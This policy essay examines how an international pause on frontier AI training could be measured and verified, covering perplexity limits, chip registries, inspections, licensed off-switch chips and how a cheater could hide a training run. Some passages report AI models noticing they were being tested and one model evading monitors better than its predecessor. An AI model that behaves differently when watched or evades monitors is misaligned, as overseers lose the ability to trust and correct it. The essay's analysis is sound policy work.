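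A lower threshold wouldn't solve the whole problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that developers now get much of a model's ability from synthetic data and from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. The rules often don't count the computing power these methods use. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a teacher model and generate its outputs, then report only the much smaller run that trained the student.

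Test results are a closer measure of what people fear. But in a shared pause, every party must run the same tests with equal effort, or the one that tests least carefully will stop last.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that others would have time to react if it broke the rules. An AI agreement could similarly forbid any combination of models and chips that would let a skilled, well-funded team reach a catastrophic ability within two years. A country with fewer chips could then keep a stronger model.

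This trigger directly measures what the other parties need, which is time to respond. However, it depends on a forecast, and the forecast is difficult because each AI model speeds up work on the next. If experts estimated two years and the truth was eight months, a party that cheated might finish before anyone reacted. The experts might also conclude that today's models already leave less than two years. The agreement would then require companies to delete models they are selling.

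### How perplexity would work as a limit

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. If it gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At 90%, the loss would be about 0.11. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text that the model didn't see in training, and call the result the pretraining loss or log-perplexity. A lower figure means better predictions.

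Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

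This makes perplexity attractive as an early warning. A developer can measure it before the riskier RL stage begins, without having to guess which abilities to test for. But there may be little time to agree on a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Another drop of about that size would bring OpenAI to the edge of Pachocki's range.

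Companies would first have to agree on the text used to measure loss. Anthropic's first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 in 2023, less than half that of OpenAI's best model in November 2026, only because the two companies measure loss differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem. The problem seems solvable, because an independent body could choose a secret set of documents and measure every company's models on it.

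### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit on its own.

Perplexity doesn't reflect what a model learns in RL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but 凤凰网 gives their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876, but also a lower score, 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself.

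A company could also make its loss look worse than it is without weakening the product after RL, for example by changing how it ends pretraining or by training the model on a different objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Faking a low score on a general index of ability is riskier, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

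*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that refuses ever to output the letter "Z" has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be brilliant at everything else. Auditors would notice this at once, but they might struggle to distinguish a subtler trick from a legitimate change in method.

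Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. A company that can't improve its pretraining will do more RL on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and if one rewards the wrong behaviour, intense training reinforces it. In Anthropic's automated alignment audits of the four Claude models in the 5.5 and 5.2 series, those with stronger pretrained bases behaved better. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

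OpenAI worries more about the opposite danger, that stronger pretrained models can reason without writing down the steps, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts the risk but argues that the models used as monitors will improve too. That isn't guaranteed, since GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors better than its predecessor in some tests.

Larsen and colleagues share many of Kaplan's doubts but still think a perplexity limit would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They treat the limit's failure to cover RL as a reason to add other limits later. This argument is persuasive only if those limits follow soon, because Kaplan warns about what companies would do in the meantime. He proposes keeping perplexity as an early warning and adding measures of general ability after training, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is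 speeding up AI research.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Countries that don't trust each other would start with an inventory of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that would record advanced chips when they leave the factory and each time they change hands, with identity checks on buyers. This is feasible for new chips, but companies and governments already own many unregistered chips.

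A small error in the first count matters. If the world has 5 million chips suitable for training and the count misses 1% of them, 50,000 chips are left out. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in 58 days.

Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, match serial numbers to the registry, and compare electricity use with the declared work. To find undeclared sites, they could look for unexplained demand for power. A cluster of 10,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each uses 10 megawatts, which is easy to measure, but plenty of factories use as much.

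It is harder to tell whether a declared chip is training a model or serving one to users (inference). In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates over fast connections, while chips that serve users can work in small groups. An agreement could therefore require each chip to connect only to a small, fixed set of others. This would hamper pretraining much more than reinforcement learning (RL), because RL resembles inference.

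Inspectors could also have the operator record what each job received and produced, then rerun random jobs on the approved model to see whether the results match. If 1% of a site's work is secret training, 50 random samples have a 39% chance of including some of it, and 300 samples have a 95% chance. Sampling works only if the operator can't keep the secret jobs out of the records.

Chips that produce their own records would help verify a pause. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines chips that could issue verifiable reports on a job, such as how much compute it used, without revealing the rest. It is still unclear whether such chips are feasible and how they might be attacked.

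*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more forceful design, in which a chip works only with a current licence. The chip generates a random number, and an authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits. Because the number changes each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence. In one of the paper's calculations, each part of a chip needs two licences a day, so the authority could shut down a violator's chips within about 12 hours by withholding new licences.

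Such licences would allow countries to respond to cheating as well as detect it. But whoever held the key for signing licences could switch off another country's AI, so China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept a keyholder from the other. If every licence needed both countries' signatures, either country could shut down everyone's AI by refusing to sign.

### The hardwired pause

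A proposed "hardwired pause" would avoid much of this inspection by changing which chips the world makes. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, describe it in a 2026 commentary carried by Mint, which summarises a report they wrote with others. Countries would halt production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips for inference, including some with an approved model's weights built permanently into the circuits. As the new chips became common, countries would phase out the older ones.

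One proposal relies on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and their mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore control the production of advanced chips, which is much easier than watching every data centre.

Chips built for a single model sell poorly today because a better model soon makes them obsolete. That problem would disappear during a pause, so companies could keep earning money from AI while training stopped. But nobody could retrain a model whose weights are part of the chip, so if users discovered a dangerous flaw, the operator would have to add outside filters or replace the hardware.

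The authors conclude that such a pause is feasible and could last for a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They argue that cheating would be hard to hide, because training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They acknowledge that the plan needs a thorough census of existing chips, and that the owners of approved models could become monopolists.

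### How easily a cheat could hide

A simple calculation can test both claims. Suppose a cheater hides 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and wants to train a model that requires 10^26 operations.

time = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second)

= 10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

Three hundred thousand such chips could perform almost 2 × 10^27 operations in six months, 19 times as many. The Berkeley estimate is therefore reasonable for a cheat who wants to go far beyond the frontier using brute force. But Anthropic reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a cheat who had Anthropic's methods and wanted only a similar model could train one with a thirtieth of those chips in under ten months.

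Copying Anthropic would take more than one training run, though. Kaplan describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A secret programme would be larger than its final training run, and its staff would have to keep quiet.

Better algorithms make it easier each year to hide a training run that breaks a pause, because the run takes less time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient annually. At that rate, a capability that takes 289 days to reach on 10,000 chips would take only 48 days on the same chips a year later. Inspectors who visited every site once every 180 days would be certain to arrive during the 289-day run, but would have only a 27% chance of arriving during the 48-day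 run if its start date was unrelated to their schedule.

The cheater could instead keep the 289-day schedule and hide fewer chips. The table shows how many chips it would need as a pause went on.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1,700 | 46 | 1 or 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 times | 5,000 | 1,250 | 310 | 10 |
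| 1.3 times | 7,700 | 4,600 | 2,700 | 725 |

The smallest numbers aren't realistic, since a large model may not fit on one chip, but the trend is clear. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, inspectors would be looking for a single rack of equipment within three years. A ten-year pause is plausible only if efficiency improves much more slowly than it does now.

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if nobody could train large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. Researchers limited to small experiments might never notice how useful such a technique was, and anyone who broke the pause using a small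 cluster would gain less from the technique.

AI may have the opposite effect. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances, many of them discovered by models, is conceivable as soon as 2027. Those models would still exist during a pause on training new ones.

Larsen and colleagues warn that a pause that limits only training would also let discoveries pile up unused. Someone could steal them, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once and recover much of the progress it had given up. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods. This would make a pause last longer, but inspectors would find it harder to check research than to count chips.

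### Responding to a cheat

Inspection deters cheating only if the loss from getting caught is greater than the gain from success. If a country would gain 10 units from a secret run and lose 30 if discovered, it benefits on average from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. The Berkeley paper emphasises that countries would deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheated would risk losing the benefits of future cooperation.

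That reasoning is weaker for AI than for trade, because a company or country that cheats may expect the new model to give it such a large advantage that future cooperation no longer matters. The others would therefore have to act before the training run finished. If inspectors needed 30 days to find a hidden cluster and governments needed another 60 to agree on a response, they could stop the 289-day run but not the 48-day one.

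If one party breaks the agreement, the easiest response is for everyone else to resume training. This requires no new powers and assures each party that it won't be left behind, but it ends the pause for everybody. Cutting off the violator's chip supply would preserve the agreement, although it would do little against a country that had already hidden enough chips to keep training.

### The positions of Washington and Beijing

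Neither government had publicly agreed to a training pause by early December 2026. President Trump responded to Amodei's September proposal by calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware reports. He also rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The voluntary accord he signed with AI companies later that month covers monitoring and auditing, but not the pace of development.

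Chinese state media criticised Amodei's plan for a different reason. China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". They had grounds for suspicion, because his plan includes keeping the democracies' lead over China as large as possible. But China Daily's criticism isn't a negotiating position, and it doesn't rule out an agreement that China helps to write.

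Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, China will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions how quickly that would happen. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. Chinese developers can learn from American models' outputs and use methods that others have already proved, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it.

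If that is right, the United States could begin without a treaty. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the country would consider any lead large enough. When she asked people in Washington how large the lead needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She attributes this more to anxiety than to measured capabilities, and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

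### Whether a shared pause is feasible or desirable

Some sceptics think companies can't restrain themselves in such a profitable market. The Homeland Security Newswire article contrasts AI with genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on precautions at the Asilomar conference in 1975. It argues that scientific rivals may hold back but commercial ones rarely do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. This is a good argument for using inspectors and penalties rather than relying on promises.

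Others suspect the companies' motives. Infobae observes that a company loses customers if it slows down alone, but not necessarily if its competitors slow down too, and asks who benefits. It puts four of OpenAI's computing contracts at a combined $710 billion, about 14 times the company's current annual revenue. A company with such large commitments might welcome a pause whether or not its models were dangerous. This suspicion is a reason to let someone other than the companies decide when a pause starts and ends, though it doesn't show that a pause would be unsafe.

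Amodei objects to a full stop mainly because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a decade-long pause would mean many deaths that faster progress might have prevented. The Berkeley authors would keep some of those benefits by letting people use approved models and by reserving training chips for open research at internationally governed sites. Someone could secretly train a frontier model at any of those sites, so inspectors would have to watch them more closely than ordinary data centres.
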